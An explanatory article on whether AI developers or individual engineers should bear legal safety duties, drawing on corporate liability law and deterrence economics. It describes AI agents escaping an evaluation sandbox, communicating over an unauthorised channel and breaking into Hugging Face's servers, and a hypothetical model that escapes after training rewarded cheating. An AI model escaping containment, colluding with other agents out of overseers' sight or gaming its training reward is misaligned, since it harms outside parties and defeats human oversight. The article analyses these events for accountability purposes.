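# Allocating safety duties between organisations and individual engineers at AI developers

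## What does it mean to place a safety duty on an organisation rather than a person?

A safety duty is a legal obligation to prevent a kind of harm, or at least to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The duty-holder is the person or organisation that must meet this obligation, and that a court or regulator can penalise for failing to. A motorist who owes a duty to pedestrians is an individual, but a factory owner who owes a duty to the people working the machines is usually a company with hundreds of staff, none of whom could keep every machine safe alone. Legislators in workplace safety, banking and aviation have long had to decide whether to place duties on companies, individuals or some combination of the two. The same choice now arises with companies that build artificial intelligence.

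Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several publish a safety framework, a document setting out which risks the company tests its models for, what safeguards each level of risk requires and who decides. The company writes the framework itself, so breaking it is unlawful only where a statute or contract makes it so.

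Experts largely agree that AI developers should bear much of the responsibility for safety. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists anonymously, in three rounds, about 24 AI risks. The specialists assigned the most responsibility for dealing with these risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as governments, regulators and standards organisations. The study broke responsibility into three parts: who can address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen. In that ranking, however, "developer" means a company as a whole rather than any of the many people who work there.

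### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People use "responsible", "accountable" and "liable" loosely, and arguments about AI companies often switch between them. Someone is responsible for a task if doing it is their job. Someone is accountable for it if they have to answer for how it went, even when a subordinate did the work. Liability is the legal consequence of failure. A court can order the liable party to pay compensation or a fine, or can imprison an individual convicted of a crime.

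Suppose an engineer sets the network permissions on a test computer. The engineer is responsible for the setting, and the head of infrastructure is accountable for it. If the setting is wrong and an outsider suffers a loss, the company may be liable even if its directors never knew about it. The engineer might lose her job but owe the outsider no compensation.

Most American claims for compensation rest on negligence, the failure to take reasonable measures against a harm, as Porcaro explains in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (2026). For a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite, courts apply strict liability, which makes whoever carries out the activity pay for the damage, however careful they were. Porcaro wants this rule for advanced AI, but concedes that courts have traditionally kept it for physical injury and property damage. Under strict liability,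 the victim would not have to find out which employee made a mistake, though the company would still have to if it wanted to prevent another accident.

### Why a company can owe a duty

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and continue to exist after its founders leave. It can also owe a duty and break it. But a company acts only through people, so courts need rules of attribution to decide whose acts and knowledge count as the company's. Courts also apply vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. A former trial lawyer, writing in IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business*, traces the idea to a Latin maxim that whoever acts through another acts personally.

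An organisational duty is one that the company itself owes, and the company can breach it without any one employee being at fault. For example, if two teams each build their half of a system competently, but the company gave nobody the job of checking how the halves work together, the company is at fault.

In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), the political theorist Dennis Thompson reviews the case for holding the organisation responsible. Supporters of this approach claim that it avoids blaming individuals unfairly, and that the organisation is best able to compensate victims and reform itself. The point about compensation is hard to dispute, because an engineer who contributes to a loss of a hundred million dollars could never pay for it. She is judgment-proof, so the threat of having to pay deters her less than the size of the harm warrants.

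Philosophers debate whether a group can be a moral agent. Thompson thinks the answer makes little practical difference, because courts can fine an organisation either way and the fine can deter and compensate just as well. But he cautions that the consequences of punishing an organisation fall on its members, and that its officials have to respond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* records the long-standing objection that blaming a group may be unjust to members who did not directly cause the harm.

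### Four possible duty-holders inside an AI developer

The company is the first candidate for a safety duty because it owns the computers, employs everyone involved, signs the contracts and has the most money. However, it cannot be imprisoned, and a fine does not make it suffer as a person would.

An organisation's directors and senior managers set its budgets, deadlines and staffing. A senior manager here means someone with a significant say in how all or a substantial part of the organisation is run. Prosecutors and attorneys general sometimes bring cases against these people and the company together. Fischer reported in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks* that Florida named both OpenAI and Altman as defendants over the marketing of ChatGPT.

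A named role-holder carries a duty because somebody has attached it to a particular post, as when a safety officer must sign a form before a dangerous test can begin. Thompson favours a version of this arrangement, in which overseers are appointed specifically to watch how the organisation is structured and to change it or recommend changes, so that after the next failure everyone knows whom to ask. Overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, and he admits that the two conflict, since inside knowledge tends to come from friendly colleagues. They are also of little use without power. Daria Hvizdalova, an executive at the software company Make, told ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* that no AI process should be running without a named owner; the article adds that the owner must be able to change or suspend it.

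Individual engineers write the code, configure the tests or monitor the system. They usually know their own component better than anyone above them does, but they may know very little about the component next to it, and they rarely decide how much time there is to make either one safe.

A law can place duties on several of these at once, and one accident can put all four in breach.

### The problem of many hands

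Deciding who should hold a safety duty is hard because many people often contribute to a single harm. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson argued that so many officials contribute in so many ways to government decisions that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands.

An AI developer can meet the problem in a single evaluation, a test of what a model can do. Suppose the developer tests how well a new model can break into computer systems, to decide what safeguards the public version requires. One team trains the model by rewarding it for completing tasks. The team knows that models sometimes learn to cheat for the reward, and it removes the cheats it finds. A second team builds the sandbox, an isolated computer that should keep the model's actions from affecting anything outside. It designs the sandbox around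 the abilities of earlier models, the only ones it has seen. A network team allows only the connections the test needs. During the run, an engineer on monitoring duty receives an odd alert, finds no damage and lets the run continue, because most odd alerts turn out to be harmless. A research manager has approved all this with the model's usual safeguards turned down, because the test can't measure how well the model hacks if it refuses to try.

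Now suppose the model escapes its sandbox and damages another company's systems. It was more persistent than the sandbox team had assumed, partly because training had rewarded more cheating than anyone had noticed. The alert looked trivial to an engineer who knew neither fact. Everyone in the chain could defend their own decision given what they knew at the time, but the danger came from how those decisions combined, and nobody had the job of examining that.

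Thompson argues that individuals can still be to blame. He defends the ordinary view that people are morally responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Everyone in the example helped to cause the harm, so their defence is ignorance, which Thompson accepts only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who did not foresee a particular slip can still be responsible if she should have known that slips of that kind were probable, for instance because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly. Thompson also rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done the same, because if it excused one person it would excuse everyone involved.

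Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar, makes a similar argument about AI. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, he holds that people choose a system's objective, training, permissions and level of monitoring, even when nobody selects its exact output. Investigators can trace those choices.

Thompson grants that the harm can exceed the sum of everyone's fair shares of blame. The philosopher Philip Pettit goes further and describes a "problem of no hands", in which a group is morally responsible for an outcome although none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that such conclusions are drawn too quickly and result mainly from the method used to reach them. If Pettit is right, no one will answer for some failures unless the organisation itself owes a duty. An investigator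 who finds no responsible individual should probably look again if Braham and van Hees are right.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tests much like the imaginary one. The tests measured how well several models, running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, could find and exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, carrying out long series of actions without a person directing each step. Agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal-only research model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, played a smaller part.

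The intrusion was serious but could have been much worse. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets apparently linked to hacking tests, IBTimes UK reported in *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

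About 1,200 agents, most of which should have been working in isolation, exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures are estimates from METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The investigators warned that the records had missed part of the activity (Exame, 2026, *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA*).

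OpenAI took about a week to recognise its role. The attack peaked between July 11 and July 13. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had driven "end to end". Forlini reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on July 19 set off an investigation, which connected OpenAI's agents to the attack the following day. The company disclosed the connection publicly on July 21.

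The agents took what OpenAI called "dangerous actions that no human directed", but different employees had each seen part of what was coming. In late May one team observed an agent using an unauthorised message channel, along with cases of forbidden internet access. Axios reports that on June 27 on-call staff traced a security alert to agents using that channel and decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the security team responded to an outage the agents had caused and made repairs, and evaluations resumed. OpenAI says the leaders of that response were not aware of the message channel or of the significance of the agents' communication. It concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to act sooner.

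It is disputed whether everyone acted reasonably. A New York Times article, republished by The Indian Express, states that OpenAI employees had raised concerns about security during model testing and that the company had ignored them. If so, some people knew of the problem but lacked the power to act, which the simple version of the many-hands account leaves out. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) quotes him calling the attack the predictable result of "an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety. A culture belongs to an organisation, and the suit names two as defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI told CBS News, for *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appears to single it out over a problem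 that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations, and judges have hardly begun to consider when a company is liable for what its agents do.

### Two worries

A duty that rests only on the organisation may leave nobody inside it feeling responsible. The company pays the fine, its shareholders bear the cost, and the manager who cut the testing schedule may already have moved to a competitor. Thompson objects that holding only the organisation responsible either blames all its members equally or excuses them all, whatever each of them did. His example is the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals so that it could concentrate on lessons. Thompson argues that an account that leaves out individuals is a poor guide for the next official who has to make a decision. The law professor Ryan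 Calo, in the article that The Indian Express carried, warns of "victims without perpetrators" when a model misbehaves in a new way.

Duties on individuals carry the opposite danger, that the penalty falls on whoever was closest to the mistake. At OpenAI, the obvious targets would be the on-call staff of June 27, who made an identifiable decision that turned out badly. Their decision was so consequential because of earlier choices about how to train the model and how far to reduce its safeguards. Other people made those choices, and they can't be traced to a single moment. Thompson observes that those who directly cause a disaster are sometimes less culpable than people higher up. Donna Wilczek, a technology executive whom ITPro interviewed, says accountability should follow "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". This is hard in practice because the logs record who was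 close to the mistake. Staff who expect the last person to touch the system to be blamed also have a reason to keep quiet about an odd alert, or to leave someone else to record it.

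## How does the law make an organisation answer for failing to prevent harm?

Courts and legislators can make a company answer for harm in several ways. These methods differ most in whether someone must first identify a guilty employee. They also differ in what a claimant or prosecutor must prove and in which side loses when the evidence is weak.

An invented case helps to compare them. An engineer at an AI developer connects a test environment to the internet to install software and forgets to disconnect it. Nobody at the company checks the connection before tests begin. During the next test, an agent reaches a hospital's network and corrupts its prescription records, and a nurse who relies on them gives a patient a dangerous dose.

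### When the employee's wrong becomes the company's

The patient would probably sue, and the simplest way to hold the company responsible is through vicarious liability. The patient must show that an employee was probably careless in the course of their work, and that the carelessness caused the injury. The company can't avoid liability by proving that it chose and trained its staff well. It must pay even if the employee acted recklessly or against express orders. The U.S. Supreme Court already treated this rule as well established in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909).

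The engineer was doing her job when she opened the connection, so the developer pays if a court finds that she was negligent towards people like the patient. Its lawyers would probably argue that she could not have foreseen an injury in a hospital. The patient does not always have to name the careless employee, but there must have been one. If everybody acted reasonably on what they knew, the company has no employee's negligence to answer for, and the patient would have to argue that the company itself was negligent in how it organised the work.

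*New York Central* extended this rule from compensation claims to criminal cases. The railroad's published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per hundred pounds. Its traffic managers privately agreed to charge one dealer 18 cents because the dealer might otherwise have sent its sugar by water. The railroad charged the full rate on the dealer's shipments and then refunded the difference. The Elkins Act of 1903 banned such rebates and treated an employee's act as the company's act as well. A jury convicted the railroad on six counts, and the trial court fined it $108,000.

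The prosecution had to prove that the managers committed the offence while using authority the company had given them, but not that the directors approved. The Supreme Court described this as "only a step farther" than the civil rule. The prosecution always bears the burden of proving the employee's crime beyond reasonable doubt, but the employee's rank does not matter. In federal law, a good compliance programme is no defence, although prosecutors consider it when deciding whether to bring charges.

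This rule is broad, but the developer in the invented case would probably not be guilty under it. The Court was dealing with crimes that consist in "purposely doing the things prohibited by statute", whereas the engineer forgot and nobody at the company meant to break into a hospital. Whether an agent's conduct could count as the company's own is a separate, unsettled question.

In 1987, in *United States v. Bank of New England* (OpenJurist), a federal appeals court let prosecutors prove what a company knew by adding together what its employees knew. American banks had to report any cash withdrawal of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller two to four cheques and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports at the time. The trial judge told the jury that if employee A knew one part of the reporting rule, B another and C a third,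 the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this would convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The appeals court answered that all large companies divide up knowledge, and that a company can't claim innocence on the grounds that no single employee had put the information together.

The jury could convict the bank only if it found wilfulness as well as knowledge, either because an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or because the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference". A former teller testified that the head teller understood that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable, and once chose not to report him because he was "a good customer". Prosecutors might therefore well have won without combining different employees' knowledge, and some later American courts have refused to combine several employees' innocent states of mind into a guilty one.

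In a case like the Hugging Face attack, a court that followed *Bank of New England* would treat OpenAI as knowing about both the unauthorised message channel and the later outage, even though different teams had dealt with them. Prosecutors would still need an offence to which that knowledge was relevant, and evidence of something worse than bad communication.

### The directing mind

English judges were more cautious about convicting companies. Under their identification doctrine, a company commits a crime that requires a guilty state of mind only if somebody who counts as its "directing mind and will" had that state of mind. Withers' *Navigating the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* (2024) dates the doctrine to a 1971 decision by the House of Lords, then the highest court. A Tesco shop had run out of the reduced-price packets of washing powder it was advertising and charged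 a customer the full price, and its manager had failed to check the shelves. The Lords held that the manager of one branch among hundreds was not the company, so Tesco could blame the failure on another person.

The prosecution bears the whole burden of proof here, and at a large company it may be close to impossible to meet. The Serious Fraud Office could not meet it when it charged Barclays over money the bank had raised from Qatar in 2008. Fieldfisher explains that the court required prosecutors to show that the senior individuals had "entire autonomy" over the deal, including its final approval. Few executives of a large company have that autonomy, because boards and committees make the final decision on large transactions. The owner of a small firm usually does have it, so the doctrine made convictions easiest against the companies least able to cause widespread harm.

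Parliament changed the rule in two steps. Section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made a company guilty of fraud, bribery and other listed economic crimes that a senior manager committed within the scope of their authority. Horder (2025), in *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, called the Act Parliament's first significant change to the common-law principles in this area. On June 29, 2026, section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) replaced section 196 with a version that covers every criminal offence. The new section passed through Parliament quietly and without amendment, according to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

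To convict a company under section 250, the prosecution must prove that a senior manager committed an offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority. Senior managers include people with a significant role in running a substantial part of the organisation's activities, and those who decide how to run them. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) advises that whether someone qualifies depends on their real influence over decisions, whatever their job title. The head of research at an AI developer would surely qualify. The leader of a team that tests models might too, if a court considered testing a substantial part of what the company does. An engineer who configures network settings almost certainly would not. RPC's *Expansion of corporate criminal liability for all crimes committed by senior managers* noted in May 2026 that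 no court had yet considered the test.

The prosecution need not show that the company authorised or knew of the manager's conduct. Mondaq notes that prosecutors can still use the old directing-mind route if that is easier. Hargreaves (2026) warns in *Section 250* that the company has no defence of reasonable procedures, however good its compliance programme. Osborne Clarke adds that a company may be guilty even when it is the victim of its own manager's crime. This is hard on a careful company, which benefits from good controls only if they prevent the crime.

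Section 250 does very little about the problem of many hands. It widens the group of people whose crimes count as the company's, but one of them must still have committed a complete offence. In the hypothetical case, a manager who never thought to arrange a check on network settings would not normally have committed one.

### Duties the employer owes directly

Workplace safety law mostly does not depend on finding a guilty person. Section 2 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 requires the employer, with the same qualification, to run its business without exposing other people to health or safety risks. An employer that fails in either duty commits a crime under section 33. Section 7 deals with employees, and section 37 with directors and managers.

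The Court of Appeal gave "reasonably practicable" its usual meaning in 1949, after a mine roadway collapsed on a worker. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it. The employer may leave the risk in place only if these would be grossly disproportionate to it.

The prosecution must prove that the employer's business exposed people to a risk, meaning a real rather than fanciful possibility of danger, but not that anyone intended the risk or knew about it. Section 40 then requires the employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. In 2002 the Court of Appeal rejected defendants' argument that this shift in the burden of proof violates the presumption of innocence, largely because an employer chooses to run the business and knows better than any prosecutor which precautions were available. That reasoning seems to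 apply well to AI developers, since outsiders can rarely see how they configure their tests.

British Steel tried to rely on the directing-mind doctrine in this area after a worker died when a steel platform collapsed during a job that one of its engineers was supervising. It argued that its senior managers had taken reasonable care and that the engineer's lapse was not the company's. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in the mid-1990s. The duty belonged to the employer, so it did not matter how junior the person at fault was. If the argument had succeeded, a large employer could have met its duty by delegating all dangerous work to people too junior to count as its directing mind.

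An organisation can't avoid its duty by delegating work to another company either. A contractor's employee was repairing a tank at Associated Octel's chemical plant when a fire burned him badly. The House of Lords upheld Octel's conviction. The Independent reported the Lords' ruling, in November 1996, that a contractor's activities on an employer's site can form part of the employer's own undertaking. XpertHR's *Employers liable under HSW Act for risks caused by contractors* concludes that an employer can't delegate its section 3 duty, even for repair and maintenance work. By analogy, an AI developer that hired a specialist firm to run its dangerous tests could remain responsible for them.

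The Chargot case did most to settle what prosecutors must prove. Shaun Riley died when the dumper truck he was driving overturned and buried him under its load. *House of Lords ruling on the burden on the Prosecution* records that, after a trial at Preston Crown Court, his employer, Chargot, was convicted under section 2, the main contractor under section 3 and a director under section 37. Investigators found weaknesses in how the site managed safety but never established exactly why the truck overturned, according to Casemine's *Chargot Limited (t/a Contract Services) and others, R v*. The Lords upheld the convictions in 2008. The prosecution only had to prove that the employer had not achieved the result the Act requires, according to LCCSA's summary of the ruling, *R v Chargot Ltd (t/a Contract Services) & Ors* (2008). It did not have to identify specific breaches, provided that the defendants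 had fair notice of the case against them.

That helps a prosecutor a great deal after an accident, but less before one. Lord Hope, quoted by SHP Online, said that when someone is injured at work, the facts "will speak for themselves". If a risk has injured nobody, he thought the prosecution would have to identify and prove what the employer did wrong. The offence doesn't require an injury, though. Lord Justice Stuart-Smith, quoted in *Regina v Associated Octel Ltd*, had ruled at an earlier stage of the case that a risk was enough to make the employer liable unless it could prove its defence. The prosecutor just needs more evidence when nobody has been injured. This matters for AI because a regulator would want to act when it found the open connection, before an agent had used it.

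Section 3 treats the invented case quite differently from how vicarious liability does. The prosecution would show that the developer's testing had exposed a patient to danger, and the developer would have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. It would struggle, because a script that refuses to start a test while the environment is online costs almost nothing. The engineer's carelessness would not matter. The developer had no check in place, but if it had had a sound checking system and had trained and supervised her properly, it might have argued that hers was an isolated slip. The Court of Appeal accepted in 1998 that a gas company could make that argument about one of its fitters.

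The duty in section 3 protects people's health and safety but not their data, so it would not apply if the agent had only copied private code, as happened at Hugging Face. Courts have also not tested whether the duty extends to an injury that an escaped agent caused in a distant hospital. A legislator drafting an equivalent duty for AI would have to decide which harms it covered.

### Corporate manslaughter

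If the patient died, British prosecutors could also consider the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. Before that Act, a company could be guilty of manslaughter only if one of its directing minds was personally guilty. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, and 193 people died. A public inquiry found carelessness at every level of the operating company. The company's manslaughter trial still collapsed in 1990 because prosecutors couldn't prove that anyone senior enough was guilty.

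Under the 2007 Act, the prosecution must prove that the way an organisation managed its activities caused the death and was a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the victim. A breach is gross if the organisation's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of it. The jury may consider attitudes and accepted practices in the organisation that probably encouraged the breach. The Act does not reverse the burden of proof, so the prosecution must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt.

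The prosecution must also prove that the way senior management ran or organised the activities was a substantial element in the breach. No manager has to be guilty of a crime, and jurors can consider what several managers did together, but the company's guilt still depends on senior management's conduct. This would be easy to prove where a firm's only director planned the work himself, as at Cotswold Geotechnical, a small firm that in 2011 became the first company convicted under the Act, after an unsupported pit collapsed and killed its geologist. At an AI developer with thousands of staff, prosecutors would have to show why the missing network check was a failure of senior management and not only of the team that ran the test.

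The 2007 Act's definition of senior management is very similar to section 250's definition of a senior manager. Addleshaw Goddard's *Corporate criminal liability through senior managers* looked for parallels in health and safety law when considering who might count as a senior manager under the 2023 Act. However, section 250 requires a senior manager to have committed a crime, while the 2007 Act requires only that senior management contributed substantially to an organisation's failure.

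Under section 18, an individual cannot be guilty of aiding or abetting corporate manslaughter, so an engineer can't become an accessory to her employer's offence by taking part in the badly organised work. She could still face prosecution for ordinary manslaughter if her own negligence was gross enough.

### Failing to prevent somebody else's crime

Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if an employee, an agent or anyone else who performs services on its behalf pays a bribe to win or keep business for it. The prosecution must prove the bribe, but it does not need to convict the briber first or show that any manager knew. The company has a defence if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had adequate procedures designed to prevent bribery.

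An organisation takes a risk if it relies on informal good sense as its procedure for preventing wrongdoing. In 2018 a London jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 employees, after its managing director had paid bribes to win contracts. The firm had reported the matter itself. The jury rejected its argument that its general policies on honest dealing and ordinary checks on payments were enough for a company of its size.

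Section 199 of the 2023 Act created a similar offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force since September 2025. It applies only to large organisations. The fraud must be meant to benefit the organisation or its clients. The organisation has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable prevention procedures or it was reasonable to have none. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority's *The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* directs organisations to Home Office guidance on what those procedures should include.

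The developer in the invented case would not be guilty of either offence. The engineer bribed and deceived nobody, so there was no underlying crime for the company to prevent. But if a salesman who knew about the open connection had told a customer that all tests ran offline, to win a contract, that could be fraud. A large enough company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The quality of its network checks would matter only to the extent that they helped stop staff from lying about them. An equivalent offence for AI would need to be based on a different underlying wrong.

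The salesman's rank would matter as well. If he were a senior manager, prosecutors could use section 250 instead, and the company's procedures would be no defence. If he were junior, they would have to use section 199, under which those procedures might be a defence. This makes some sense, because a company can supervise its junior staff more easily than the people who run it. But where a company has done everything that could reasonably be asked of it, its liability would depend on whether the employee counts as a "senior manager", which can be arguable.

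### Corporate culture

Australia's federal Criminal Code lets prosecutors use a company's culture to prove its guilty state of mind. For a crime that requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, they must first prove that an employee, agent or officer committed the prohibited act in the course of their work. They can then attribute the required state of mind to the company by proving that its culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law in question, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. The Code defines corporate culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the whole company or in the part where the activity took place.

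For crimes of negligence, the Code allows a court to find a company negligent even if no individual was, by considering the conduct of all its employees together. An inadequate system for passing information to the people who need it can be evidence of this negligence. Of the laws described here, this one comes closest to addressing the problem of many hands.

The prosecution must prove that the company had a bad culture, which is hard. Written policies nearly always forbid breaking the law, so prosecutors have to use emails, bonuses, ignored warnings and staff testimony to show that the company's real habits were different. They have seldom tried. California's complaint that an internal culture at OpenAI put growth ahead of safety would face the same difficulty if a conviction depended on proving it. A prosecutor under section 3 of the 1974 Act doesn't have to prove a bad culture and can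 instead ask the employer to justify its conduct.

### Who really pays

All these methods end in a fine or an award of damages, which a company pays with money that would otherwise have gone to somebody else. This was the main objection of the railroad's lawyers in *New York Central*. They argued that fining a company took the property of every stockholder, "punishing the innocent for the guilty", because the stockholders had not authorised the rebates and had no opportunity to defend themselves.

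The Supreme Court replied that the company had profited from the crime and could act only through its agents. It added that the ban on rebates had proved impossible to enforce effectively when Congress punished only individuals, because the benefit went to the railroads. If companies were immune, the Court thought, the government would lose its only effective means of control.

This answer is stronger for shareholders than for staff. Shareholders receive the profits when a company cuts corners, and they can lose no more than they invested. A technician who loses her job because a fine has forced cuts may have gained nothing from the offence. English courts can soften this effect by considering how a fine for a safety offence would affect employment. That protects staff but weakens deterrence somewhat, and it does not hold the manager who made the decision responsible. The trial court in *New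 York Central* fined both the railroad and its assistant traffic manager, Fred Pomeroy, $18,000 and $1,000 respectively on each count.

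## Who should bear the penalty, the firm or the employee?

It is not obvious that fining Pomeroy as well as his railroad prevented more rebates than fining the railroad alone would have, though it may have seemed fairer. Economists who study deterrence look for penalties that lead people to take a precaution whenever the harm it prevents outweighs the money and effort it takes. They count the effects on everyone, including the engineer's effort and the victims' losses. This approach leaves out much of what people want from punishment, such as a public statement of blame, but anyone can check its calculations.

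Suppose an engineer at an AI developer can check a test environment before a dangerous test. She would want $50,000 in extra pay for the effort. The check cuts the chance of a $100 million harm from 2% to 1%. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so the check reduces expected harm from $2 million to $1 million. That reduction is much larger than $50,000, so she should clearly do the check.

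### When the choice makes no difference

If the developer must pay for the harm, it will pay the engineer an extra $50,000 to do the check. It still expects to pay $1 million in damages, because a 1% chance of the accident remains. If the engineer must pay for the harm instead, and can afford to, she will do the check because it saves her $1 million. But she will only take the job if her salary also covers her effort and the $1 million she still expects to lose. In both cases she does the check and the developer spends $1,050,000 on top of her ordinary salary, because the employment contract shifts her expected penalty back to the developer.

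*The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement* (Segerson and Tietenberg, 1992) sets out the conditions for this to work. The firm must be able to observe how careful the employee is, or tie her pay to the fines the firm incurs. Pay must also respond to the firm's decisions about risk, so that staff can demand more from a reckless firm. The firm must be free to adjust pay as much as necessary, the penalty must be the right size, and both parties must be able to pay it.

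They warn against charging both parties for the full harm. For a $100 million harm, the developer and the engineer would together owe $200 million, so they would be willing to spend up to $2 million on a check worth only $1 million. They also note that if employees dislike risk more than companies do, fining the company is better even when both penalties would produce the same care. Few engineers would take on a 1% chance of ruin if they were paid only the expected loss.

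### An engineer who cannot pay

A more realistic engineer has $1 million of assets, so she is judgment-proof for the other $99 million. Doing the check reduces her expected liability by 1% of $1 million, or $10,000. The check takes $50,000 of effort, so she skips it. It would save the developer $1 million in expected liability, so the developer can easily afford to pay her to do it. On these figures, the law should put the penalty on the developer.

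This works only if the developer can tell whether the engineer did the check. A manager can see that she completed a checklist, but not how hard she looked for problems. The developer may therefore have to base her pay on whether an accident happens. She will do the check only if an accident would cost her at least $5 million, since 1% of $5 million is $50,000. She has only $1 million to lose. A $4 million bonus for every accident-free test would make up the difference, but the developer would then be paying almost $4 million to save $1 million.

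A company can give an employee more to lose by paying a higher salary. Shavell, in *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability*, imagines an operator at a nuclear plant who could earn $50,000 elsewhere. If the plant pays him $70,000, he will be more careful, because he would lose the extra $20,000 if an accident cost him his job. The company gains if his extra care reduces its expected liability by more than $20,000. But the extra pay is a cost to the company and only a transfer from society's point of view, so the company will tend to offer less than would be best for safety. High pay also makes the product cost more than it should, which discourages people from buying it. As a result, the best level of damages for the company to pay may be above or below the harm. Shavell advises caution about this result, partly because the state can also punish employees directly.

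Dismissal is probably a weak threat to an AI engineer whom several competitors would like to hire. The company may also have no chance to dismiss her because, as Segerson and Tietenberg point out, damage may appear only after an employee has left, and it may be impossible to trace an accident to one person. In their model, it is better to penalise the employee if pay can't reflect her care but can reflect the company's decisions, and better to penalise the company in the opposite case. If pay can't reflect either, both need their own penalty. This last case resembles an AI developer where managers decide how much time a test gets, engineers decide how carefully to prepare it, and neither decision affects anybody's salary.

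### Fines and prison for employees

The most influential argument for punishing employees as well as firms is in Polinsky and Shavell's *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (1993). They assume the state can take more from an employee than the employer can. A company that sues an employee has to find the employee's assets, and an employee who fails to pay won't go to jail. But someone who faces jail for an unpaid criminal fine may borrow from friends and relatives to pay it.

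In their example, an accident does $500,000 of harm. The chance of an accident is 4% if an employee is careless and 1% if he is careful, and being careful costs him $2,000. He will work only if he expects to earn at least $30,000 after subtracting that cost. His employer can't observe whether he is careful, and the most it can do after an accident is withhold his pay.

To attract a careful employee, the company must promise $32,323 for a year without an accident. A 99% chance of receiving that sum, minus the $2,000 cost of taking care, is worth $30,000. But the employee would do better by being careless, since a 96% chance of $32,323 is worth $31,030. He is therefore careless, and the company knows it. Each employee costs the company $50,000 a year, with $30,000 in expected pay and $20,000 in expected damages.

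Now suppose the state fines the employee $100,000 after an accident, from assets his employer could not reach. The company has to promise him $33,333 to compensate him for the risk of the fine. He expects to keep $30,000 if he is careful and $28,000 if he is careless, so he is careful. The company's total cost falls from $50,000 to $38,000, or to $37,000 if the court subtracts the employee's fine from the company's damages. Polinsky and Shavell recommend this deduction because otherwise the company pays for part of the harm twice, once in damages and once in wages.

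Surprisingly, the company gains from a fine on its own staff, because the fine provides a form of discipline that the company could not impose itself. According to Polinsky and Shavell, charging the company more than the harm would usually not achieve this, because a company that pays for all the harm is already doing what it can to make its staff careful. They make an exception for companies that might escape liability. A company that is held liable for only half the harms it causes should pay double the harm each time.

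Under strict liability, the AI engineer would have to face a $5 million penalty to have enough reason to do the check, which is far more than any court could collect from her. She risks the penalty even if she does the check, so checking only lowers her chance of paying from 2% to 1%. A negligence rule halves the penalty needed. If the court penalises her only when she failed to check, checking lowers her chance of paying from 2% to zero. A $2.5 million penalty is then enough, since 2% of $2.5 million is $50,000, the same as 1% of $5 million. For this reason, Polinsky and Shavell would make employees liable only for negligence. They would keep strict liability for the company, so that the price of its product still reflects the accidents that happen despite proper care.

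The employee still has only $1 million, so prison is the only way to make up the rest of the penalty. The threat of prison would have to be as bad for her as losing the other $1.5 million. Prison is expensive for society, which pays for the building and guards and loses the prisoner's work. But if the rule is clear and employees obey it, the state rarely has to imprison anyone.

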